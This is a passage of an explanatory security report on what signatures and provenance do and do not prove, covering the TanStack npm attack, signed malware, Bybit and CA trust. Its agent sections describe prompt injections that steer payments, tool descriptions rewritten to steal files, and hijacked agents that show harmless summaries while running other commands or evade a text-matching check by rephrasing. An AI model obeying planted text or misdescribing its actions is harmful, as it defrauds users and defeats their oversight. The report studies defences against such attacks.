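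An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, less than half an hour after the last of them appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own and says it was partly lucky. The malware had broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and both runs failed. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### What build provenance asserts

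The attestations followed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for recording how a piece of software was built. A SLSA build attestation identifies the build platform, the source code and the settings. SLSA's Build specification sets three levels of assurance.

Level 1 only requires provenance to exist, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, so a user can detect any change made to the package after the build. According to the specification, forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform must prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and must keep its signing secrets away from the build steps the developer defines.

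At Level 2, the user therefore has to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at Level 3 the user has to trust the platform.

Level 2 still stops some attacks. If a fraudster registers an impostor package on npm, he can sign it and get provenance for it, but the provenance will name his own repository. A user who checks for the real repository will reject the package.

### The dispute over Level 3

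On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, wrote that the malicious packages had "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Hartman repeated the claim a week later and advised companies to stop treating provenance as sufficient. If the claim were right, the attacker would have defeated SLSA's highest build level.

In its reply, the SLSA project agreed that the signatures were valid but said that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. On a Level 3 platform, no build can plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's signing secrets, or affect the environment of a later build. The TanStack attacker did all three. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack when the attacker tried to pass altered files through the cache.

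The project has an interest in defending its own standard, and after any successful attack it could argue circularly that the platform had never really met Level 3. But here the weakness was a known part of the platform's design. TanStack confirms that GitHub let a check on an outsider's proposed change share a cache with a release, and says that a researcher had documented the danger in 2024. The attack therefore defeated Level 2, and it does not show how well a true Level 3 platform would resist other attacks.

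Security specialists saw a valid signature and assumed the platform had protections it did not have. A valid signature looks the same whether or not the platform isolates its builds, so a verifier has to find out from another source whether it does.

The SLSA project also concedes Level 3 isolation shows that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, but not that the source code or build settings were benign. A maintainer who added malware to the source would still get a valid Level 3 attestation. The standard also doesn't cover the setting that let an outsider's code run in TanStack's repository. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else controls, so its users have to trust that person.

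Stricter rules for accepting provenance would have stopped some attacks but not this one. A rule that required the expected platform, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 versions. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes other attacks, in which the attackers created their own workflow on a side branch of a repository and gave it the filename that npm expected. npm accepted the packages and displayed valid provenance for them. The token included the branch name, but npm did not check it by default, so a project could have blocked those attacks by changing one setting.

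For the TanStack attack, the SLSA project suggests two checks that don't depend on the signature. The first is an alert for packages published from a failed run, which would have caught the attack within minutes. The second is for independent parties to build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. The altered cache would not have affected their builds, so their packages would have differed from the malicious ones. This comparison works only for software that builds identically every time.

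### Earlier malware with genuine signatures

Windows checks signatures on programs and shows the user the verified publisher's name, and antivirus products often skip files with a valid signature. This gives malware authors a reason to obtain signatures.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. It included device drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found in *Certified Malware* (2017) that the practice was older and more common than Stuxnet suggested. They took records of signed malware from the security company Symantec and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products had flagged. Of these, 189 were correctly signed, using 111 different certificates. The earliest dated from 2003.

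The researchers then worked out how the attackers had got each signature. If a certificate was used to sign both malware and ordinary programs, it probably belonged to an honest publisher whose key had been stolen. If it was used to sign only malware, a CA had probably issued it to an attacker who had posed as a real company or invented one.

In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and found malware signed with 11,797 certificates from public CAs.

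| How the attacker got the signature | Certificates, 2017 study | Certificates, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Stole the publisher's key | 72 | 238 |
| Infected the publisher's machines | 3 | Counted with stolen keys |
| Posed as a real company or person | 22 | 184 |
| Invented a company | 5 | 114 |
| Unknown | 9 | 11,261 |
| Total | 111 | 11,797 |

Where the cause is known, false identities account for about a quarter of the certificates in the first study and more than half in the second. This may not be a real shift, because the 2026 classification starts from the reasons CAs gave when they revoked certificates, and they had revoked only 2,072 of the 11,797. The cause is therefore unknown for 95% of all the certificates in that classification.

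Publishers often did not know that someone else was signing with their keys. When Kim and colleagues wrote to ask them, eight replied, and five of those had been unaware of it. In the later study, 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate programs after the theft. A website owner can search public logs for certificates in its name, but a software publisher has no comparable list of everything signed with its key.

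The three certificates from infected machines are the closest precedent for TanStack. A virus called Induc altered files that the programming tool Delphi used to build programs, so every program a developer built afterwards contained the virus. Developers signed these programs themselves and sent them to customers, so nobody had to steal a key. Symantec recorded Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which belonged to Delphi developers.

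Some attackers didn't need a valid signature. In 101 of the 325 signed files that Kim and colleagues first identified, the attacker had copied a signature from another program, so it did not match the file. When the researchers copied signatures onto known ransomware, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least one sample that they had caught before. These products apparently treated files as safer because they had a signature, without properly checking it.

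### Agents that sign injected orders

TanStack's workflow was dangerous because it both took in material from outsiders and could sign. An agent also takes in outside material, and it can sign in designs such as Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated prompts.

Suppose agent A reads an email containing a planted claim that the finance manager has approved a new bank account for supplier V. A passes this on to agent B and asks it to pay V's invoice into the new account. The software signs the message, and B finds the signature valid because A did send it. The money then goes to the fraudster unless B has a rule about which accounts it may pay.

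If agents sign all their messages, an outsider has to break the cryptography to change A's message on its way to B or to send B a message in A's name. But someone who can put text in front of A, like whoever wrote the email, can give a false order without a key, just as the TanStack attacker needed no npm password.

An agent is also harder to protect than a build platform. The TanStack attacker had to combine three flaws, and fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Level 3 protects a build by keeping outsiders' material away from it. A company can't keep suppliers' emails away from an agent whose job is to read them, so it has to separate the agent from the key instead.

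### A signer the agent cannot reach

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes this separation. If an agent holds its own key, Ghosh writes, a lying agent "signs its own lie". Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), published in October 2026, gives every key to a separate service called the signer. The system works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer for permission. The signer applies the company's rules, asks a person if the rules require it, and records the decision in an append-only log that the agent can't write to.
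2. For important calls, a separate gateway carries out the action and reports the result to the signer. If the agent carries out the call itself, the signer records the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent writes a message to another agent, it attaches log records as evidence for its claims. The signer checks that the message names the right sender and signs it.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the evidence, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The agent's word alone is never enough to prove anything.

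In the example, agent A can still repeat the false statement about V's account. But a record of the manager's approval can exist only if she gave her approval to the signer herself. Agent A has no such record, so B will mark the claim as unproven and can refuse to pay.

Ghosh compares this with SLSA's principle that the build platform should produce the provenance, rather than the build's own steps. In both cases, evidence about the party under suspicion no longer comes from that party.

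The records also have to support the exact claim. An agent names its own calls, so it could name a file read "refund-81-approved" and ask a person to approve it. The log would then contain a genuine approval with a misleading name. PCM therefore requires the receiver to check what the person saw and approved. Receivers must also interpret the records in the same way. Ghosh found that some software reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 127.0.0.1 and other software as 87.0.0.1, so two honest verifiers could disagree about which server an agent had contacted. PCM treats such ambiguous claims as unproven.

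Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained a lie. PCM accepted 10 of the lies, rejected 626 and delivered the other 76 with the claim marked as unproven. In all 10 failures the evidence was genuine but out of date. For example, a sender cited a program's earlier test pass even though someone had since changed the code and the new version had failed. The A2A protocol on its own accepted all 712 lies. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712.

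These results show that the design does what Ghosh intended, but the comparison favors it. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the other protocols mostly establish who sent a message or authorized a purchase. They were not built to check whether an agent had really run its tests. The 76 flagged messages are also safe only if the receiver pays attention to the flag, and a language model receiving them may not.

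PCM does not try to make an agent's intentions trustworthy, as Ghosh notes. A compromised agent can still send any request that its grants allow. Suppose the manager has approved a grant that lets A order payments of up to €5,000 for supplier invoices but does not restrict which accounts can receive them. The planted email leads A to request a payment of €4,800 to the fraudster's account. The request contains no false claim about an approval or a test. The signer confirms that A sent the request and signs it, and B finds that the grant covers it.

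The signer is also a new target because it holds every key. An intruder who controlled it would be in the same position as the one who controlled DigiNotar's servers. PCM assumes this does not happen, and Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different machine or in a different organisation from the agents. The separation is worthwhile because ordinary software that applies fixed rules is easier to secure than a language model that reads strangers' email. But an email can still mislead the people whose approval the signer requests.

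### Signed skills and tool listings

Agents also load other people's add-on packages, called skills. A skill takes effect as soon as a user copies it to the right folder. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts with all the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. A skill can include a list of the tools it uses, but the list is optional and may be incomplete, so even a signed list would not limit what the skill can do.

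Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a study that examined the code of 31,132 skills and found signs of malicious intent in about one in twenty. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about one in 600. The true figure is probably between the two, because the first study counted suspicious patterns and the second counted only confirmed cases. A single campaign can also sharply raise the proportion in a registry. In March 2026 Cisco reported that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about a fifth of the registry's skills.

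Registries' own checks miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 came from three registries that claimed to have security checks.

Nobody seems to have counted how many skills are signed, but the number is probably small. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing protocol for skills as future work. Similarly, *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, send their tool lists without signatures. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), public MCP servers do not publish attestations.

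There is no good evidence on how often malicious skills have valid signatures. The nearest documented cases involve packages that agents and their developers install. Hartman reports that the TanStack malware spread to packages from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. It also added itself to the settings file of Claude's coding tool to survive a restart. An agent that installed one of the 84 malicious TanStack versions would have run the malware with its own credentials, even if it had checked the provenance first.

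Signatures on skills would still stop a stranger from publishing a skill in a known company's name or altering one after its release. They would do less against campaigns like the one on ClawHub. The proposed signing protocol would tie each skill to an account with an identity provider, but an attacker can open an account and sign malicious skills with it. The signatures would be valid and would correctly identify the account, even though nobody had a reason to trust it.

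A genuine publisher's signature also doesn't establish what the software does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the signature on an MCP server covers any hidden routine or compromised third-party component along with the rest of the code. An MCP server usually runs for the agent's whole session and receives the data from every call the agent makes to it. A malicious server that reads invoices could therefore collect the bank details from all of them. Testing before installation may not reveal this, because the hidden routine can stay inactive during the test.

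A company can reduce the risk by approving an exact release instead of a publisher. It stores the hash of the version it has examined, and its agents refuse any other version, even one validly signed by the same publisher. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, dates the last good version of most affected TanStack packages to 15 March. A company that had approved only those versions would not have installed the malware in May.

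The same method works for tool listings. *MCP-38* describes an attacker who waits until a company has approved a server and then rewrites a tool's description to include instructions for stealing files. If the agent's software stored a hash of the approved description, it would detect this change, but not a change in code that the server loads from elsewhere while running, which the hash does not cover. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* adds that approving a server should not mean approving all its tools, and has the agent's software refuse any tool not on a separate list.

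Approving exact releases takes more work than trusting a publisher. Each security fix has a new hash, so agents keep running the vulnerable version until someone at the company examines and approves the new one.

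## What is signed, and who judges whether an action fits it

The fifth premise is that what the signer signed settles which actions are permitted. Assume that the other four hold: the finance manager's key is safe, her certificate is correct and current, and she may order supplier payments. The verifier still has to get from her five words, "pay this month's supplier invoices", to a payment of €4,800 to a particular account. Someone or something has to judge meaning at four points along the way:

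1. The manager decides whether to sign the request in front of her.
2. Someone turns what she wants into words or fields that a verifier can use.
3. When the agent requests a payment, something decides whether it counts as one of this month's supplier invoices.
4. The account number arrives in an email, so something decides whether that email may supply it.

### What Bybit's signers saw

On 21 February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, using signatures that Bybit's own staff had made. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline. At least three people had to use a service called Safe{Wallet} to approve any transfer from it.

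The thieves appear to have broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to inject a script aimed at Bybit's wallet, according to an interim investigation reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Bybit's staff then set out to make a routine transfer. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* cites his account that every signer's screen showed the correct address. But the data they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one that let the thieves empty it.

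Requiring several signatures protects a company if its signers make mistakes independently. In the Bybit theft, one altered page deceived all the signers, even though, according to S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience* (2025), they were senior staff. They could have checked the transaction on the hardware devices they signed with, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved it without verifying its full details there.

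The same trick would work on the finance manager. Her screen could show a payment to the supplier's usual account while the data she signs contains the fraudster's. Her signature covers the data, and a verifier has no record of what was on the screen.

### When the agent describes its own action

Agents make this problem worse, because the agent often writes the description that the user approves. In an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, a hijacked agent presents a harmless summary and runs a different command, or pads the message until the dangerous part scrolls out of view. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) expresses the flaw as a formula. Current confirmation screens compute the description σ as

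σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label from the web page and m is text from the model. An attacker can influence both. The paper's alternative is

σ = g(θ(a), I)

where θ(a) stands for the true parameters of the action, such as its recipient and amount, and I is the user's original intent. The software then shows the result in a place that the web page cannot alter.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) builds part of such a system for agents that run commands on a computer. A program outside the agent reads the command, undoes disguises such as encoding, and lists its likely effects. It also ties the approval to a hash of the command, so the agent can't substitute another afterwards. In one example, the agent describes its action as applying editor settings, but the program warns that the command will run code from the internet.

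Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 published ways of abusing ordinary Unix programs. It identified a specific danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as commands it could not inspect, and let 133, or 10.0%, through without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool was not on its list of trusted programs. Users warned about most of their commands will probably stop reading the warnings. A longer list would reduce the number of warnings, but all 133 misses involved programs already on the list.

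Weng did not test whether people understand an accurate description. The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass it or interfere with the approval screen.

Payments are easier to describe than commands, since a payee, an account number and an amount fit on a small screen. An accurate display would have given Bybit's signers a good chance of noticing the theft. It would help the finance manager less, because it would correctly show the fraudster's account number and, as with PAuth's prompts, she would still have to check that number against the supplier's details on file.

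### Approvals that leave out the consequences

An approval can name a command exactly without specifying what the command will do. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who approves "npm run build", a standard command for building a JavaScript project. The project's files determine what that command does, so it runs a local script in one version and fetches something over the network in another.

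The team compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They sorted the effects into six classes, including file changes and network access, and found that 40 records omitted at least one class. General knowledge of the command, such as knowing that installing a package writes files, would have filled the gaps in 23 of the 40. Reading the project's configuration beforehand would have completed four more. Thirty of the incomplete records came from test cases the team built, and the other ten came from 11 runs on real public projects.

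These are counts of incomplete records, not of unauthorized actions. The team called a case a witnessed violation only if there was evidence that someone had approved that exact command in that exact setting and that the effects had followed from it. None of the 40 cases met this test.

Fuller records also meant more interruptions. In a further trial on 17 workflows, adding predicted effects to each record before the approval reduced the number of missing effects from ten to three. But the trial's policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of those, the command alone would have suggested every kind of effect the run had.

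Software vendors have had to fix similar flaws. In 12 of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the approval did not cover what the agent went on to do, even though nothing had changed since the approval. A change after approval can cause the same mismatch. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for a call that has a different effect by the time it runs. If the manager approves a payment to "the account on file" and someone then edits the file, the money goes to a different account even though the approved wording is the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state of the records at the time, so approval of an invoice lapses if the company later blocks the vendor.

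Several sensible approvals can also add up to something the user never wanted. An agent might ask to update a supplier's contact details, then to copy them into the payment system, then to pay the supplier. A manager could approve each request and only later discover that the first one contained a fraudster's account number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the user the combined consequence of the pending action and the earlier ones.

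### Signing a sentence or a set of fields

The manager can reduce the number of approvals by signing a general instruction in advance. The instruction can be a sentence or a typed grant, which is a set of fields with fixed meanings. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a typed approval for publishing a make-up quiz. It lists the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times, includes a hash of the questions, and applies only if nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

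The table compares the manager's sentence with a grant for one supplier, V.

| What the verifier needs to know | Signed sentence | Typed grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive money? | "Supplier", which might include a new one | V, at the account in the company's register |
| How much? | Whatever the invoices add up to | Up to €5,000 per payment |
| When? | "This month's", which could mean issued, received or due this month | Until 31 December |
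| For what? | "Invoices" | No field |

A program can check every field in the typed grant. To fill in the fields, someone has to decide what the manager means by "this month's", but they can do so before the agent reads any invoices, and they can ask her. If she signs the sentence instead, this decision comes later, when the agent already has the fraudster's email in its input. However, the typed grant omits the sentence's restriction that the money is for invoices, so it would permit any payment to V within the limit.

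Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for shopping agents uses signed documents called mandates. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes three. An intent mandate records what the user wants to buy and when. A cart mandate fixes the items, price and shipping, and a payment mandate authorizes the payment to the merchant. The cart mandate resembles a typed grant for a single purchase. A user who signs one has seen the finished cart and only needs to judge whether she wants it.

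But the protocol's designers also want agents to shop while the user is away, as *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains. In that case, the user signs a document before the agent assembles the cart. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) calls this document an open mandate and the one for the finished purchase a closed mandate. The protocol links the two cryptographically and ties the open mandate to the agent's key.

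The link proves which open mandate the agent was using, but not that the purchase is what the user wanted. If she asked for "a warm coat for under €200 before Friday", a program can check the price and the date, but something else has to decide whether the coat is warm.

Even a well-chosen field is useless if no software enforces it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that version 0.2.0 of the AP2 specification leaves limits on the payee unenforced. The payee is the most important field in the invoice case. *Whispers of Wealth* adds that the signatures do not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. An agent that has read the altered invoice could put the fraudster's account number into a properly formed mandate.

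### Matching a tool call to the request

Users can't list every step of a task in advance, so a grant that a program checks strictly will sometimes block legitimate work. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine fixed rules with a model that can extend the grant. Their system works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model converts the user's request into typed grants. Each one names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from, such as the request itself or the output of a particular tool.
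2. When the agent proposes a call, a program compares its arguments with the grant. If the user asked for a payment of $100 to BillPay, a payment of $100 to Mallory fails.
3. If no grant covers the call, a separate model decides whether to issue one. It sees the user's request and the kind of arguments the call needs, but not their values. The program then checks the call against the new grant.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 21.2% to zero. When not under attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3% without it. The table shows how the results changed when parts of the system were removed, using another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, and Llama 3.3 70B.

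| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Model judgments per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
| ToolFence without new grants | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |

Most of the protection comes from a program that checks arguments. The model that issues new grants adds nothing to security, but without it the agent completed fewer tasks than an undefended one. Eliminating semantic judgment after the signature therefore means the agent will do less.

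In a separate test of 285 unauthorized calls and 227 legitimate ones, ToolFence allowed all the legitimate calls and five of the unauthorized ones. All five came from a single banking task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The program had no basis for blocking these calls because the number came from the user, its most trusted source.

Longer attacks were more successful. In the AgentLAB benchmark, the attacker spreads the deception over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. Depending on the model, 20% to 38% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the rates may have changed. The cause is harder to remove, because a judge that is allowed to approve unforeseen steps can approve a harmful one if the attacker makes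 it look necessary.

ToolFence would probably also pay the altered invoice. It allows a value if the user named the source and the value came from that source. One of its prompts gives the example of a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. That request authorizes the amount and recipient stated in the file. The manager told the agent to pay the invoices, and the fraudster's account number comes from an invoice.

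### When untrusted text supplies an argument

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that an agent that reads text that attackers can write needs a separate authority check for protected fields. Deciding what the check should accept is difficult because, as with FIDES, a strict rule blocks legitimate invoices and a lenient one lets a fraudster's account number through.

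*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to judge an agent's action by tracing where its text came from. The system records fragments of what the agent reads, along with their sources, and looks for the same fragments in later tool calls. If text from an untrusted source appears in a call that crosses a protected boundary, the system can refuse the call. It uses no language model, and it takes authority only from the operator's settings and from approvals recorded by the software that runs the agent.

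The paper's headline figure is 153 attack-chain records, each showing whether a model carried out or refused an attack that the team ran. The team collected many of these records without AGATE running, so the figure is not a count of attacks that AGATE blocked. The records are more informative about the models than about AGATE. Models carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text revealed its purpose, and in 23 of 52 when routine wording concealed it. The two groups used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model asked to spot suspicious instructions will miss more of the ones that look like ordinary work.

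Two of the business scenarios used forged approvals. In one, a file in the agent's memory claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had authorized no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund because no real approval existed beyond the text in the file. In the other, a similar file claimed approval to delete a mailbox permanently. AGATE refused one call because it contained text from an untrusted source. After the agent rewrote the parameters, the text no longer matched, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

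AGATE also interfered with ordinary work. It refused at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, with eight refusals in total. Five occurred because the agent was legitimately reusing content from a file, and two because of misleading matches between file names. The eighth correctly applied the rules. The team did not measure whether the refusals prevented the agent from finishing.

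Both kinds of error follow from matching text. A match can show that an argument was copied, but honest agents copy things too, and an agent can avoid a match by rephrasing what it copied. In the invoice case, the agent's job is to copy an account number from a document into a payment. The company has to decide whether the document is an acceptable source for that field, which it can't determine by comparing text.

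### How models respond to signs of authority

One possible remedy is to tell the model which messages are signed and let it weigh them. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such information. In each task, the model received a claim, such as that a manager had approved an expense, and chose between acting on it and taking a safer step, such as asking for confirmation. Each task had two versions that looked the same to the model, but the claim was true in one and false in the other.

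They then varied the text accompanying the claim. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim across 60 tasks.

| What accompanied the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unsigned) | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Language of authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A statement that the source's identity was verified | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
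| Stale or out-of-scope provenance | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Look-alike metadata that gave no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The models acted on true claims about as often as on false ones, because nothing they could see distinguished the two. The accompanying text changed only how often they acted, and not always sensibly. Nemotron acted most often when it saw meaningless metadata, and never acted when it was told that the source was verified. Claude never acted, even when the claim was true. But in an earlier experiment that combined verified identity with delegated authority, Claude acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often than when the claims were unsigned, with a similar increase for true ones.

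These models only read descriptions of signatures. In another experiment, ordinary software checked the signatures at a gate in front of the tool. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron still requested the action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The gate stopped all of these requests, as its design guaranteed. The verifier therefore works even if the model ignores signatures, provided that every action has to pass through the gate.

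The gate can't tell whether a properly signed claim is true. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut of an action *x* as the smallest number of signers whose joint approval is enough:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that may authorize x

If any one manager can approve a payment, κ is 1. If the company requires two out of three, κ is 2, and an attacker has to compromise two of them to get a false claim through. In a test with Llama, no false claims got through when the attacker controlled fewer than κ signers, and all of them did when the attacker controlled κ or more. The calculation assumes that honest signers do not sign false claims, but at Bybit at least three honest signers approved the theft.

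### Does signing only move the judgment?

A sceptic could conclude from this that signing moves the judgment elsewhere without removing it, since the manager's signature shows that she approved something but not whether she was right to. If she signs a sentence, a model has to interpret it. If she signs a set of fields, someone has to choose them and maintain the supplier register they rely on. If she approves each payment separately, she has to judge each one, possibly from a screen that shows false details.

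*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) supports part of this objection by treating the integrity of the agent's judgment as a separate requirement from the integrity of its instructions and data. For example, signing an instruction to review a manuscript would not prevent text planted in the manuscript from swaying the agent's verdict, even if the agent followed the instruction and read the right file.

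Moving the judgment from the model to the manager can make it much safer. The manager can decide once, in advance, about a few fields whose meaning is clear. She can do this without reading the attacker's text, and the company can hold her responsible for the result. A model that judges each payment has to decide repeatedly, while reading text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

Repetition matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly approves 2% of fraudulent invoices, and that its errors are independent. The probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

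1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A program that compares account numbers with a register returns the same result for all 50, because the number will not match however the fraudster rewords the invoice.

The ToolFence results fit this argument. The model that writes its initial grants has read nothing from the attacker, and removing the fixed checks on arguments made successful attacks almost five times as common. But the agent completed fewer tasks when everything was decided in advance. Bybit is evidence against relying on responsibility alone. Its signers were accountable for a single transaction, and they approved it because they could not see what it was.

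### Two payments with the same signatures

Suppose the agent requests two payments of €4,800 to supplier V on the same day. It attaches the same signed instruction and the same grant to both. One payment is for goods that V delivered, and the other is fraudulent.

If the verifier sees only the signatures and the manager's sentence, it has the same information in both cases. Let I₁ and I₂ stand for everything it can see about each payment, and F for its decision rule. Then

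if I₁ = I₂, then F(I₁) = F(I₂)

and the verifier must treat the payments alike. Zhang, Xia and colleagues prove a version of this for approval records, which holds even if the rule makes some decisions at random. Such a rule might get both right by luck, but it can't be certain to. To separate the payments reliably, the verifier needs more information, and what it needs depends on the fraud.

| What is false | Result if the manager signed the sentence | Result if she signed a typed grant | What could reveal the fraud |
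|---|---|---|---|
| The account number on the invoice | A model or a person has to judge | The verifier refuses the fraudulent payment | V's entry in the register |
| The delivery, because the goods never arrived | A model or a person has to judge | The verifier allows both payments | A delivery record from the warehouse |
| V's entry in the register, because a fraudster persuaded the manager to add a second account | A model or a person has to judge | The verifier allows both payments | A phone call to V |

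The typed grant clearly succeeds in the case of the altered account number, because the manager had already decided where V's money should go.

The warehouse still has to record the missing delivery, and a fixed rule can then check that record. This again shifts the judgment to someone else, in this case the person at the warehouse, who is best placed to make it.

The false register entry is the sceptic's strongest example. The fraudster deceived the manager before she signed, much as ToolFence's five mistakes began with a false account number in the user's own request. The typed grant makes the fraud easier to repeat, because the verifier will approve payments to the false account every month until the grant expires. A model or a clerk reading each invoice might notice that V's bank details had changed.

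The company can defend against this by checking each change to the register. Suppliers seldom change banks, so even a company that could never call about every invoice can call the supplier about every new account number, using a phone number it already had on file.

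## Who decides which signers are trusted

The company can settle a doubtful account number by phoning supplier V because it already has a phone number for V that it trusts. A verifier checking signatures also needs a starting point it already trusts. Each certificate in a chain depends on another key. Because the number of keys is finite, the chain must either return to a key it has already used, which proves nothing, or stop at a key that the verifier accepts without anyone else's signature because someone chose to accept it.

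On the web that choice belongs to the root programs, of which Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the largest.

### How a CA gets onto the list

A CA applies to each program separately and submits its written policies and its auditors' reports. Mozilla also opens applications to public comment. MK reports in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* that eMudhra cited its work for India's income tax department and army when it applied in 2018. Those contracts showed that the company had important customers, but little about how it would generate keys seven years later.

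The programs trust different CAs. Unmitigated Risk (2025) reports 43 CA owners in Chrome's program and well over a hundred in Microsoft's. Hurst, who writes the blog, co-founded a company that sells compliance software to CAs. Microsoft's list included Fina, which issued the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, although Fina had only about 200 unexpired certificates.

Most of the detailed rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, one of the voluntary industry bodies that Grindal (2024) describes as a system of private governance. A proposal passes only if two thirds of the CAs voting and a majority of the browser makers voting support it. But the forum cannot remove a CA from a trust store, and browser makers can impose stricter rules. In 2019 a proposal to limit certificates to about a year of validity failed because too few CAs supported it. The next year Apple announced that Safari would reject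 certificates valid for longer than that anyway. The CAs complied because few customers would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone.

### What audits check

Every year each CA hires an outside auditor to test whether it follows the rules. Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal* criticises this arrangement because the auditor wants to keep the CA as a client, works from samples whose scope the CA chooses, and often focuses more on whether a policy exists than on whether the system behaves correctly.

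Small samples can easily miss rare errors. Using Entrust's audits as an example, Unmitigated Risk puts the share of certificates reviewed at about 3%. If an auditor picked 3% of Fina's certificates at random, the chance of including at least one of the twelve false ones would be about

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

The affected intermediates had issued no certificates to customers, so auditors would not have found eMudhra's weak keys by sampling more customer certificates. eMudhra stated that two audits missed the flaw, without saying what the auditors examined. The forum's rules require an auditor to witness the creation of a root key or review a recording of it, but only recommend this for intermediates that the CA runs itself. Even an auditor in the room might have missed the fault, because it was in the code that the script ran.

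It would have worked better for staff to have each new CA sign a message, then check the signature against the public key in its certificate. eMudhra's faulty revocation lists of May 2025 were an accidental version of this test. Mozilla Bugzilla lists the resulting case as resolved, so outside reviewers also saw the symptom without finding the cause. After the keys became public, eMudhra again chose its own reviewer, KPMG. Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) describes KPMG as independent.

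### Public incident reports

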